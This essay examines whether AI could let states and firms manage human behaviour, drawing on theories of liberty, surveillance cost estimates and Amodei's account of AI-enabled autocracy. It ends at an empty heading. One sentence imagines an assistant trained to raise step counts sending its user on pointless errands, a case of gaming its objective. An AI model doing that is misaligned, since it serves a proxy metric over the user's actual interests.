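# Could AI be used to manage human behaviour? The case for aligning AI with individual freedom

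## What managing behaviour means, and what counts as freedom

Behavioural management is the deliberate shaping of what many people do, by observing, predicting and influencing them, and by rewarding or punishing them. Governments, employers, churches and advertisers practised it long before computers. Some writers worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could make it cheap, continuous and personal, so that a state or firm could steer a whole population by influencing each person individually. Some of them conclude that developers should build AI to serve individual freedom. Whether they are right depends partly on what such systems can do and partly on what freedom is, which philosophers have long disputed.

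Imagine that Mara's health insurer gives her an AI assistant that arranges her day. Each morning it puts three lunches at the top of her screen, picks a route to work, sorts her messages and suggests something for the evening. She can ignore all of it. The insurer has set the software to get its customers walking more and eating better, and it may change those settings at any time. After a year Mara walks to work, has lost weight, and no longer goes to the choir that kept her out late on Thursdays. She does not remember deciding to give it up. She says she is happy. Is she less free than she was?

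Her insurer takes four steps. First, it observes her through her phone, which records where she goes, what she buys and when she sleeps. Second, it predicts her behaviour using a model trained on many customers' records, which estimates that she will skip her walk when it rains and that she responds well to anything involving her sister. Third, it influences her by having the assistant put the walking route first on a wet morning, beside a photograph of her sister hiking. Fourth, it enforces the behaviour through rewards and penalties, lowering her premium if she keeps up her step count and raising it if she does not. Her reaction to each prompt becomes a new observation, so the predictions improve over the year. Removing a step changes the kind of activity this is. Observing and predicting people without influencing them is research or spying, while a poster can influence people without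 any observation of them.

### Persuasion, nudges, manipulation and coercion

"Influence" covers several different things. One is persuasion by reasons, which gives a person considerations she can examine and reject. Sætra and Mills (2022), in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, give the example of software that shows a voter how her preferences match each party's programme. If she changes her mind, she knows that she has done so and why.

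A nudge is a change in how options are presented that alters choices without removing options or changing their cost much. Coeckelbergh (2023), in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, gives the example of making meatless dishes easier to choose. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement by deceiving her or exploiting a susceptibility she does not notice. Sætra and Mills describe a party that, just before an election, fills a voter's feed with people she admires in situations suggesting that they voted for it. The party makes no argument or request and relies only on a warm feeling. Coercion penalises a choice or blocks it, as when a social network warns a user that it will ban him if he posts a certain picture.

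Sætra and Mills sort these cases by whether the influencer's intentions are open or concealed, and by what happens to the target's will. A threat is open, and it leaves the wish to post the picture intact but makes that wish useless. Open persuasion changes the will. Hidden manipulation also changes it, but without the person noticing, which Sætra and Mills call "subversion of the will". Their scheme has no separate row for nudges, I think because a nudge can resemble either persuasion or manipulation. A list that puts the salad first is close to persuasion if a line above it explains why, but close to manipulation if it is timed for the hour when Mara's data show her to be tired. Sætra and Mills worry most about the manipulative kind, since personal data let the nudger aim at an individual's weak points, improve general theories of what people are susceptible to, and tailor both the content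 and its delivery.

Mara's assistant nudges her with the order of the lunches and probably manipulates her with the photograph. Whether the premium coerces her depends on how much it costs her and whether another insurer would cover her.

### Four accounts of freedom

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1959) wrote that a person has negative liberty to the degree that nobody interferes with what she does. Isaiah Berlin was a political theorist at Oxford, and he first gave the text as his inaugural lecture in 1958. He held that coercion requires other people to interfere deliberately where a person could otherwise act, so someone is not unfree just because she cannot jump ten feet in the air. By this standard Mara has lost very little freedom. The tram still runs, the café still sells cake, the choir still meets, and the only obstacle is the premium.

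Mara's happiness does not affect whether she is free in the negative sense. Berlin argued that if liberty meant the ability to do what one wishes, a tyrant or a "hidden persuader" could liberate people by conditioning them to lose their original wishes. He called the result "the very antithesis of political freedom". Negative liberty therefore has to count every open option, including those a person no longer wants. The choir is still open to Mara, so even with Berlin's correction, little is wrong with her year on the negative account. Coeckelbergh likewise concludes that nudges in general leave negative freedom intact but damage autonomy.

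Sætra and Mills disagree, holding that acting on one's will counts as liberty only to the extent that the will formed without interference for which other people are morally responsible. On their view, the photograph interfered with Mara much as a wall across the road would have. This seems right about the photograph, but it gives up part of the appeal of negative liberty, which was that an observer could call someone free or unfree without investigating how their wishes arose.

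Positive liberty concerns who or what determines what a person does. For Berlin, it begins in the wish to be one's own master, moved by one's own reasons and not by outside causes. In this sense Mara looks less free, because her day is arranged around someone else's purposes. Setting out a view he traces to Kant, Berlin says that manipulating people towards goals that the reformer sees and they do not, even for their own good, treats them as objects without wills of their own. He puts offers of reward in the same class as threats of force, so the insurer's discount is no better than its surcharge.

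But positive liberty can easily be used to justify control. If Mara is divided into a higher self that wants health and a lower self that wants cake, the insurer can claim to serve the real Mara and make her freer every time the assistant overrides her lower self. Berlin thought that a great deal of tyranny had been justified this way. He accepted that people may sometimes coerce a man for his own good, but not that the man has therefore chosen it. Under positive liberty, Mara can thus count as free or unfree depending on who describes her true self, and an insurer with a year of her data will have plenty of material to support its own description.

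In a 1962 interview reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin added that someone who holds this second ideal may not mind how much his rulers pry into his life, as long as they are his own people. He saw no way to reconcile the two senses. *Against 'engineers of human souls'*, a study of his early political writings, finds elements of positive liberty in his own outlook, so he was not simply a partisan of the negative sense. It also finds that he feared technocratic management would come to regulate private life in Western democracies too.

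The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading modern exponent of republican liberty, holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*). The standard illustration is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. He is still unfree, because his master could interfere at any time. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit told Mounk that, as a rough test, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

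On this account, Mara is unfree because the insurer can change the settings whenever it wants, and she would be unfree in this respect even if it never did. The photograph and the choir are irrelevant. Pettit argues this against Berlin using Berlin's own image of doors. Suppose a door stands open only because the door-keeper likes me. If that were enough for freedom, I could free myself by flattering him, which is absurd. Freedom therefore requires both that the doors be open and that no door-keeper have the power to shut them. Mara needs an arrangement that removes the insurer's uncontrolled power, and a nicer insurer would not provide that.

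Pettit denies that signing a contract settles the matter, even though Mara could perhaps cancel hers. He points to employees who may leave in principle but put up with a great deal in practice because leaving is expensive. If Mara's cover depends on the assistant, she is in something like their position.

Pettit's account also allows restrictions that look severe from outside. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob's power over her is not arbitrary, because he answers to her for how he uses it. If Mara had chosen her own assistant and told it to hide every cake shop in the city until the next day, nobody would dominate her, even though it would restrict her far more than the insurer's assistant does.

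Critics reply that non-domination just means being securely left alone. Pettit answers that an exceptionally benevolent master also provides that security, but is still a master. I think a harder case for him is the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a community's rules regulate life down to the smallest detail, but always by public and non-arbitrary procedures. Its members are at nobody's mercy, yet they have hardly anything left to choose. A behavioural management scheme with published rules and a fair appeals board could look just like that, so republican liberty needs to be combined with some measure of non-interference.

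Autonomy is self-rule: a person judges by standards that she has formed and can revise herself. It is narrower than Berlin's positive liberty, because it requires no view about which of her selves is the real one. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, a chapter on algorithmic systems, requires two things for it. A person must be competent, with beliefs and values that are authentically her own, and her social circumstances must support her. The chapter describes someone who grows up in a closed religious community whose leaders restrict information. As an adult this person faces no external barrier, acts on her own values, and may even have the money to leave. She still lacks freedom in one sense, because her upbringing has narrowed what she can conceive of wanting. (The chapter adds that nobody should infer from an invented case that real believers suffer from false consciousness.)

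Mara's autonomy depends on how she came to stop going to the choir. She cannot say why she stopped, and she cannot inspect or change the standard the software used to rank her evenings. If the assistant had told her that it was listing the choir last because she slept badly on Thursdays, and she had thought about it and agreed, she would have spent the same evenings at home with her autonomy intact.

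Agency is the capacity to get what one wants, and Mara has gained it. She is fitter, she is on time, and her messages get answered. The chapter describes practical agency as deciding, planning and carrying out plans, and holds that a person can do all of this without governing herself. Its example of a voter in a wheelchair shows why agency matters. Nobody forbids him to vote, but he can't because the polling station has stairs and no ramp. An assistant that found him an accessible way in would give him a real benefit. The same system can therefore increase a person's agency while eroding her autonomy, and a survey of whether users are getting what they want will measure only the gain in agency.

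### Skinner's challenge and Chomsky's reply

All of this assumes that a person who governs herself differs from one whom others control. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner denied this difference. He was known for experiments on conditioning, in which rewards ("reinforcers") make the behaviour that precedes them more likely, and in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) he applied the idea to society. In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971), the linguist Noam Chomsky quoted the book at length to criticise it.

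In the passages that Chomsky quotes, Skinner argued that all control over behaviour comes from the environment, so leaving a person alone only hands him over to another part of it, such as chance, custom or advertising. He considered persuasion a form of control too, and said that the defenders of freedom tolerate it because it works badly. For him, the remaining problem was to engineer controls that work better and hurt less, using rewards instead of punishments. He thought the designers should belong to the group they control. Skinner would have seen no loss in Mara's case, because her environment had always arranged her day and the new arrangement is meant to improve her health.

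Chomsky's main reply to Skinner is that persuading someone is different from conditioning them. An argument persuades a rational person because its conclusion follows. If it worked only by pointing to pleasant stimuli, it would be just as persuasive with its steps shuffled. A doctor who proves to a smoker that he will die of lung cancer may change the smoker's behaviour very effectively without conditioning him. Chomsky also thought that control by reward alone could be as bad as control by punishment. He argued that, on Skinner's principles, a university that promoted only those who wrote what the designers of the culture approved would leave academic freedom intact, so long as nobody punished the rest.

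Chomsky is convincing on persuasion, but his argument does not apply to the other three kinds of influence, which are nudges, manipulation and threats. Much of the rest of his case is that Skinner had no evidence for a working technology of control, which was a judgement on the behavioural science of 1971. Chomsky thought it conceivable that full knowledge of a person's genes and history would predict very little of what she does, and he left that question to science.

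Part of Skinner's point also holds, because Mara was never free of influence. The café put its cakes by the till so that customers would buy them, but it did not know how she had slept. Before the assistant, many people influenced her in different directions, most of them knew almost nothing about her, and she could play one off against another. Now a single organisation does the observing, predicting, influencing and enforcing. Someone who accepts that all behaviour has causes can still object to this change.

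### Aligned with whom?

In AI research, alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims, or respect the limits, that someone has chosen for it. This is technically hard because developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and training can produce behaviour they did not intend. For example, an assistant trained to raise step counts might send Mara on pointless errands.

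If the engineers succeed, the assistant will do exactly what the insurer intended, so it will be well aligned with the insurer. But "aligned" doesn't specify whether the assistant's aims should come from Mara, the insurer, the company that trained the underlying model or the government that regulates all three, and their aims will sometimes conflict.

"With Mara" is also an incomplete answer, because her aims might be what she taps on at eleven at night, what she says when somebody asks her, or what she would want if she were better informed and thought it over. The last sounds the most respectful, but it brings back Berlin's "real self" and lets a software company say what that self wants. The choice among accounts of freedom also makes a practical difference. A developer who cared only about negative liberty would forbid the assistant to block or threaten, a standard Mara's current assistant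 already meets, apart from the premium. One who followed Pettit would want to know who can change the settings and who can stop them. One who cared about autonomy would make the assistant disclose its reasons and let Mara rewrite the standards it uses.

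## The case that AI lets states and firms manage people

Mara's insurer uses software because no company could afford a human coach for every customer. Governments have faced the same shortage of staff. A ruler who wants to control a whole population needs people to watch it, read its messages, judge who is dangerous and make the arrests. They cost money, and some of them refuse orders. The argument about states is that if machines can do this work, control becomes cheap, the ruler depends less on people who might refuse, and the population may never get another chance to remove him.

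### The shortage of watchers

The usual illustration is the Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany. At its height, its network included 91,105 full-time employees and an estimated 189,000 others, according to EBSCO's *Stasi*, or roughly one person in sixty in a country of some sixteen million. The state also had to make the work attractive. The historian Philipp Springer, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, lists the job's attractions as a feeling of power over one's fellow citizens, the Stasi's promises of interesting work and perhaps a posting abroad, and a very secure job.

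Somebody has always had to make sense of the information that surveillance collects. In a March 2026 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that this still limits surveillance in the United States, because no agency employs enough people to watch all the video, match up all the payments and read everyone's messages. AI could supply that labour. A model that handles images and sound as well as text can turn a video frame or a phone call into a written description that other software can search. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but dramatically reduces the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance at scale.

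People who resist have to find one another, plan and argue. The philosopher Chris Bertram (2026), in *Into the darkness?*, fears that AI could analyse their conversations as they happen, allowing the police to arrest them before they act. He doubts that even private acts of rescue would remain possible. If a family hid people in its basement, the readings from the house's smart devices would change, and software could detect that they no longer resembled those from neighbouring houses. Bertram hopes these fears are unfounded, and he doesn't claim that any police force can do this today.

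### What it would cost to watch every camera

Patel estimates the yearly cost of using AI to monitor 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. His estimate uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The model reads images for ten cents per million tokens, the small units into which a model breaks its input. If it looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, and each frame takes 1,000 tokens, one camera produces 8,640 frames a day, or 8.64 million tokens, which cost 86 cents to process. That is about $315 a year per camera and $31.5 billion for all 100 million. Patel rounds this to $30 billion, or around $90 for each person in the country.

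He then assumes that AI of a given ability becomes ten times cheaper every year, so the same job would cost $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. The arithmetic is correct, but his suggestion that a government could easily afford all this by 2030 depends on the assumed fall in price.

The figure covers little more than processing the images. Patel prices only the tokens that go into the model, so generating notes and comparing them would cost extra. The cameras belong to shops, householders, transport authorities and many others, so a government would have to obtain their footage, transmit it and store it. It would also need to identify the people in it. If a note reads "Woman in a green coat, crossing", another system would have to match her face or her phone and follow her from one camera to the next, and she may walk out of view within ten seconds.

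A model watching the cameras would also make mistakes. With 864 billion frames a day, wrongly flagging one in a million would produce 864,000 false alarms daily.

More computing could deal with some of this. A second model could check the first one's alarms, and a careless government might not check them at all. Patel's figure may be too high for a state with modest aims, since software can skip frames in which nothing moves, and finding out who attended a meeting takes only a few cameras near the door. His estimate makes it plausible that a rich state will be able to afford to analyse its camera footage. We can infer much less from it about whether the state can get the footage or what it could do with the results.

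### Records that companies already hold

Patel thinks the US government already has most of the access it needs to records other than video. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they hand to a company. Patel writes that the government may buy or obtain data in bulk from banks, phone carriers, internet providers and email providers, and read it without a warrant. On his account, some forms of mass surveillance have always been legal but impractical.

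That was too sweeping even when he wrote it. The Supreme Court had already held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026).

On 29 June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had used a geofence warrant to find a man who robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. Such a warrant requires a company to disclose which phones were in a certain area at a certain time. The Court held by six votes to three that this was a search, despite the third-party doctrine (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia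 Inquirer, 2026). The Court did not decide whether this warrant was reasonable and sent that question back to the court of appeals (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

However, the police in *Chatrie* demanded the records, so the ruling did not close the "data broker loophole", which lets a government buy them instead. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a few weeks before the ruling, urged Congress to close the loophole because AI makes bulk data far more revealing than it used to be.

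The ruling also doesn't cover what people say to each other in public. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a government recording every conversation on every street corner, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. In the past, nobody could have sorted through that much speech, but AI could transcribe it all and piece together the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

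### People who can refuse

Rulers with a list of disloyal citizens have still needed police, soldiers, jailers and clerks to act on it. Amodei argues that this has limited how cruel autocracies can be, because people are often willing to be inhumane only up to a point.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as institutions gradually replace them with AI, develops the point into a theory of why states serve their populations. It gives at least as much weight to states' dependence on their people as to elections, the more visible reason. A state funded by taxes on its people's work has a reason to educate them, and one that needs a large and willing army has a reason to give its soldiers political rights. Governments mostly rely on people complying without force. Even a totalitarian state needs human agents in its security service, which limits how badly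 it can treat the families they come from. The officials at the bottom of every hierarchy interpret the rules and may decline to apply them.

AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, the government depends on them for revenue and has less reason to invest in schools. Automated police and weapons do not desert. Software that drafts laws and decides cases removes officials' discretion, and may leave citizens with rules too complicated to understand without another AI. The paper adds that such systems, if their operators keep control of them, would not take bribes, build rival power bases or object on principle. This makes them attractive to honest reformers as well as to tyrants. Crime might fall and public services might improve while the government lost its reasons to listen to citizens.

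The best evidence for this theory comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Their governments tax citizens little, which gives citizens less reason to engage in politics, and can use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. But oil states still employ human soldiers, so they don't show what would happen if a ruler could do without them. Norway, meanwhile, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Dependence on people is one reason states answer to them, but established institutions can apparently also hold states accountable, at least while humans staff those institutions.

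### Amodei's four tools

*The Adolescence of Technology* lists four uses of AI that could create or entrench an autocracy. Amodei is writing about what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. In January 2026 he thought such systems might be only one or two years away, or considerably further. His scenario requires much more capable AI than Patel's, which needs only a cheap model that can describe a picture.

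One tool is the fully autonomous weapon. Amodei pictures millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by its own AI and all coordinated by a more capable one. Such a swarm might defeat any army, and a government could also use it domestically to follow every citizen. His main worry is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". A coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, but a handful of people might operate a drone army by themselves.

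In his account of surveillance, powerful AI could break into most computer systems and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A government could then list everyone who disagreed with it on any issue, including people who had never said so, because the system would infer their views from other things they said and did. It could spot disloyal groups as they formed and stamp them out before they grew.

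The third tool Amodei describes is personalised propaganda. An AI agent could use what it had learned about someone over years to shape all their opinions, and he thinks that much more powerful versions of today's models could essentially brainwash many or most people. He points to "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" as signs that current models already have a strong psychological influence on some users. These cases are weak evidence for such a large claim, because they don't show anyone using a chatbot to choose what people believe about the government. The experiments on persuasion are better evidence.

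Finally, AI could give strategic advice. Amodei calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century German chancellor, and expects it to work out how best to combine the other tools and invent new ones.

These tools correspond closely to what Mara's insurer does. The state Amodei describes uses surveillance to observe people and predict their behaviour, propaganda to influence them, weapons to enforce its demands, and strategic advice to coordinate all of this. But the insurer's worst penalty is a higher premium, and Mara can ignore the photograph of her sister. The state doesn't need its propaganda to work on everyone, because it can use weapons against those who aren't convinced.

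He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing system of high-tech surveillance. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get round those safeguards. Undemocratic countries with large data centres come third and AI companies last, and he admits that this is awkward to say as the head of an AI company. He still wants democracies to arm themselves with AI. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, but would allow autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI under close scrutiny, because democracies may need them for defence.

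### Could such control last for ever?

Tyrannies have ended through revolt, coup, defeat in war and the death of the tyrant. To make one permanent, AI would have to stop each of these from ending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state able to predict unrest could stop it long before it became a threat, and so remove the last resort that populations have always had. Automated forces cannot mutiny as conscripts can. As for foreign rescue, Amodei fears a world of rival autocratic blocs like those in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but with powerful AI. No bloc could conquer the others, and the people inside would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

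*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A regime controls its human servants through ambition and fear, but it can't put software on trial or in prison, so "machine loyalty" is not real loyalty. The regime would be relying on technologies that develop in ways it can't predict or punish. If AI delivers its promised productivity gains, it will also leave the regime with growing numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens.

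Disaffected citizens threaten a government only if they can organise, and the surveillance would prevent that. The doubt about the AIs' loyalty is more serious, but it would disappear if engineers solved alignment. Patel observes that successful alignment would look like an army of extremely obedient workers. A permanent tyranny of this kind therefore requires engineers to solve alignment in a way that makes the AIs obey the ruler.

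Even then, a dictator with an AI-run army would have to trust the few people who can change its instructions, and any of them could take his place. He would have fewer people to fear than Stalin had, but each would be more dangerous. A coup would not free the population, since the new ruler would inherit the same system. Permanent control remains the most speculative step in the argument, because no state has yet governed without large numbers of human subordinates. The argument that AI makes repression cheaper and harder to resist doesn't depend on control being permanent.

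### How firms manage people

Companies were using software to shape behaviour well before anyone proposed an automated police force. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard, calls their business "surveillance capitalism". CJR's *How can we fight back against surveillance capitalism* (2020) describes it as a kind of corporate power based on digital surveillance and driven by the demands of the advertising industry. In Zuboff's account, companies collect far more data about people than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers and others who profit from knowing. Predictions are worth more the more often they come true, so companies have a reason to influence the people whose behaviour they predict.

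In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) explains how the steering works by comparing two ways of influencing a driver. A speed hump is a nudge that never changes, so it slows everyone who doesn't want a jolt, including ambulance drivers. A driver can ignore Google Maps too, but when she misses a turning, it suggests a new route based on her position and live traffic. Yeung calls the second kind a hypernudge, a series of nudges that a system keeps revising for each person.

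This revision uses three kinds of feedback, and Mara's assistant could use all of them. When she ignores the walking route, the assistant changes what it shows her next. Her response also goes back to the insurer, which can store it and use it for other purposes. And if the insurer finds that other customers walk more after seeing a photograph of a relative, the assistant will start showing Mara photographs of her relatives too.

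Yeung also stresses scale. A speed hump acts on one or two cars at a time, whereas a change to Facebook's software can reach millions of users. Her example is an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without notifying them, to see whether the emotions in other people's posts would affect their own. She doubts that asking users for consent would make such methods legitimate. She calls hypernudges "extremely powerful and potent" because they are networked, pervasive and constantly updated, but a system can have all of these design features and still change people's behaviour only slightly.

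Employers can be less subtle because they control people's pay. Software can assign each task in a warehouse, time it, compare the time with a target and report whoever falls behind, so one manager can supervise many more people than she could watch herself. Informed Comment (2025) reports that the number of large employers with monitoring tools doubled between 2020 and 2022, and that over three-quarters of 2,000 employers in a 2023 study used some kind of surveillance on remote staff, including internet monitoring, eye tracking and voice analysis. These figures are second-hand, and they do not show how much monitoring changes behaviour. But the four steps are most clearly combined in the workplace, where the same employer observes, predicts, instructs and can dismiss. Pettit's worry about employees who cannot easily afford to leave applies directly here.

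### Two aims, one set of records

A firm and a state usually want different things from the people they manage. The firm wants revenue, and it has no reason to care what Mara thinks of the government as long as she renews her policy. It must also keep her from leaving, unless she has nowhere else to go. An authoritarian government cares a lot about what she thinks, and can use force to stop her from leaving. Amodei notes that AI companies have the data centres, the expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, and mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. The law bars them from building much of what an AI autocracy would require.

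But states and firms can each supply what the other lacks. The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow gives an example in a summary of his views published by Boing Boing (2020). Apple designed the iPhone so that only Apple can decide which apps run on it. The Chinese government noticed this and ordered Apple to remove apps that gave people in China privacy from the state. Apple had built this control for commercial reasons, and the government could use it without building anything itself.

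Governments can also buy the records that firms collect for advertising, and they can pressure firms that refuse to cooperate. Patel, writing after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, points out that the US government controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law, and awards contracts to the companies that AI developers rely on for chips and funding.

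Companies can also influence governments. Amodei cites the East India Company, which took on many powers of a state, and the American Gilded Age, when industrialists gained great power over government. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely control AI alone.

### Doctorow's objection

Doctorow shares much of Zuboff's alarm, but he thinks she misunderstands where technology companies get their power. A company that sells advertising has a strong incentive to tell its clients that it can change what people buy. Doctorow thinks anyone who says these companies control minds gives them far too much credit. He doesn't believe that they used big data to build a "mind-control ray" for selling fidget spinners, or that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, hijacked it to make people racist.

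Doctorow explains the same facts by monopoly. If the dominant search engine serves wrong answers, people will believe them without any psychological technique, because they look nowhere else. When four or five companies run an industry, they can agree on the policies they want and have plenty of money to pursue them. Lock-in keeps customers from leaving, which lets a company decide how they may use their own devices and who may repair them. His remedy is to enforce antitrust law and let people control their own technology. By his account, Zuboff thinks breaking up the companies would not be enough, because they can already shape the choices that a working market depends on.

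The objection also applies to Yeung and Amodei. Yeung infers the strength of hypernudges from how they work, and Amodei, who predicts that AI will be able to brainwash most people, runs a company that sells AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast false, but it is a good reason to want evidence from someone else.

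The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, replied that both surveillance and monopoly are problems, and Mara's case suggests why. Breaking up her insurer would help if one of the new companies offered cover without the assistant. But if managing customers cuts claims, every company may include an assistant, and she could choose only which company manages her. Antitrust law also doesn't stop a government from buying the records.

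More importantly, most of the argument about states holds even if Doctorow is entirely right about persuasion. A secret police that can find every dissident doesn't have to change anyone's mind. Doctorow warns that the dossiers companies compile can be used to compromise and neutralise opposition, and his example of the iPhone involves no manipulation. His objection does weaken the idea that a firm or a state could make people want whatever it chose. But he was writing in 2020 about targeted advertising, before millions of people began having long conversations with AI systems that can answer their doubts one by one. Only experiments can show how much difference that makes.

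## The case for aligning AI with individual freedom

If software makes it cheap to manage people, a government could ban the worst uses or slow the technology down. Some liberals, in the older sense of people who put individual freedom first, would prefer that developers build each AI system to work for the person using it.

The Spectator Australia's *How can we develop AI that helps, rather than harms, people?* (2025) supports aligning AI with individual freedom. It argues that friendship, family, wisdom and creative work are goods people have to pursue by their own effort, sometimes getting hurt, and that AI threatens to become an "autocomplete for life" that leaves them passive. The article opposes the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI for control, but also opposes pauses in AI development and the European Union's AI Act. It argues that restrictions adopted for safety or equality could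 let a handful of companies capture the regulators and take over the field.

Four arguments support this position. They need separating, because AI may weaken one of them and leave another untouched.

### Why people should choose for themselves

People usually know their own circumstances better than anyone who might choose for them. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill accepted that other people's customs are evidence of what works, but argued that their experience may be too narrow, they may have misread it, or it may not suit the person deciding.

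The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made a similar argument against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. A panel of experts might have all existing scientific knowledge but would still lack what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. A planner who works from statistics can't use such facts, because compiling statistics means grouping together things that differ. In the same way, the insurer's software has data showing that Mara sleeps badly on Thursdays, but perhaps none showing that the choir is where she sees a friend whose husband has just died.

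AI weakens this argument. Hayek's planner had totals for whole industries, whereas Mara's assistant has detailed records of Mara and could learn about the friend from her messages. But Hayek was also concerned with people's ends, and only they know how important each one is relative to the others. No record shows how much the friend matters to Mara compared with an hour's sleep, and she may not know until she has to choose. *What do we want AI to align to?*, a blog post by sakimarquis, describes the same difficulty on a small scale. When translating from Chinese, the writer wants a model that follows instructions without changing the meaning, but at other times wants one that argues back. Most requests fall somewhere between the two, at a point that is hard to describe in a prompt.

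Mill's second argument would hold even if the assistant judged all this perfectly. He thought that people exercise perception, judgement and self-control only when they make choices, and that these faculties, like muscles, grow stronger only with use. Someone who acts out of custom gets no practice in working out or wanting what is best. Mill conceded that such a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asked what they would be worth as a human being. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try cases and say prayers, and thought that replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

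This argument leaves open which choices matter. If Mara stops choosing her lunch, she may give more thought to her work, and nobody's character depends on picking a route to the office. It also relies on an ideal of the active, self-directed person that not everyone shares. But if the ideal is right, a more accurate assistant makes things worse, because Mara will have fewer reasons to overrule it.

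The third argument concerns knowledge that nobody has yet. Hayek gave the example of tin becoming scarce, perhaps because a mine has closed. The price rises, so people who use tin begin to use less. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive, so people use less of those too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in roughly the right direction without anyone giving an order, and hardly any of them know the cause. Mill wanted something similar for ways of life. He thought people should be free to try "experiments of living" at their own risk, so that others can see how they turn out.

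People get much less clear feedback from their lives than from markets. A manufacturer who wastes tin loses money, but Mara can't look at a price to see what she lost by giving up the choir. Her insurer can run thousands of experiments on its customers and learn from them quickly, but these are experiments in raising step counts, and it has no reason to share the results. If every customer's evenings follow the same model, there will also be fewer unusual lives for anyone to learn from.

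Finally, people disagree about what makes a life good. sakimarquis points out that some pursue wealth, others art and others family, and that a healthy society agrees on rules, such as property rights and free speech, that let people pursue different goals. A powerful AI that enforced one view of the good would oppress everyone who held another. Even if everybody shared a view, it would be a mistake to fix it permanently, because values change. An AI aligned with the values of a few centuries ago would seem bizarre today, and our values may seem just as bizarre to our descendants.

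Disagreement alone doesn't persuade everyone to accept liberal rules. A believer who is certain that most people are damning themselves may want an AI that stops them. Liberals can remind him that he doesn't know whose view will be enforced, and that it probably won't be his. That gives him a reason to accept liberal rules, but only if he doesn't expect his side to win. The rules also aren't wholly neutral, since an assistant that serves each individual will help a young woman leave a community whose elders think she belongs to it.

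### Tocqueville's gentle master

Liberals have feared a kindly form of control since long before computers. In *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear*, a chapter of *Democracy in America*, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville compared future rulers with the Roman emperors. The emperors could take anyone's property or life, but they couldn't control most of private life, so their tyranny fell heavily on only a few people. He thought no ancient ruler had the information or administration to supervise each subject personally, but AI might supply both.

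Tocqueville expected democratic nations to be ruled by guardians rather than tyrants. He described an "immense and tutelary power" that provides for people's security, arranges their pleasures and manages their main concerns. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, this power aims to keep people in childhood. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it surrounds people with small, complicated rules until they stop using their own will.

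He also held that freedom may matter less in great things than in small ones. A rare, harsh demand affects few people and leaves the rest of life alone, whereas control over minor matters reaches everyone every day and never provokes a revolt. Elections don't solve the problem, because people who have lost the habit of running their own affairs will choose their rulers badly. Lunch, the walk to work and a free evening are minor matters of this kind, and Mara would feel silly protesting about control over any of them.

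This has not been a very accurate forecast about government. Democracies built large welfare states in the twentieth century, and their citizens went on arguing, striking and voting governments out. But a welfare office sees each claimant only now and then and applies the same rules to thousands of people, so it can't suggest what each of them should do this evening.

### Koralus on nudging at scale

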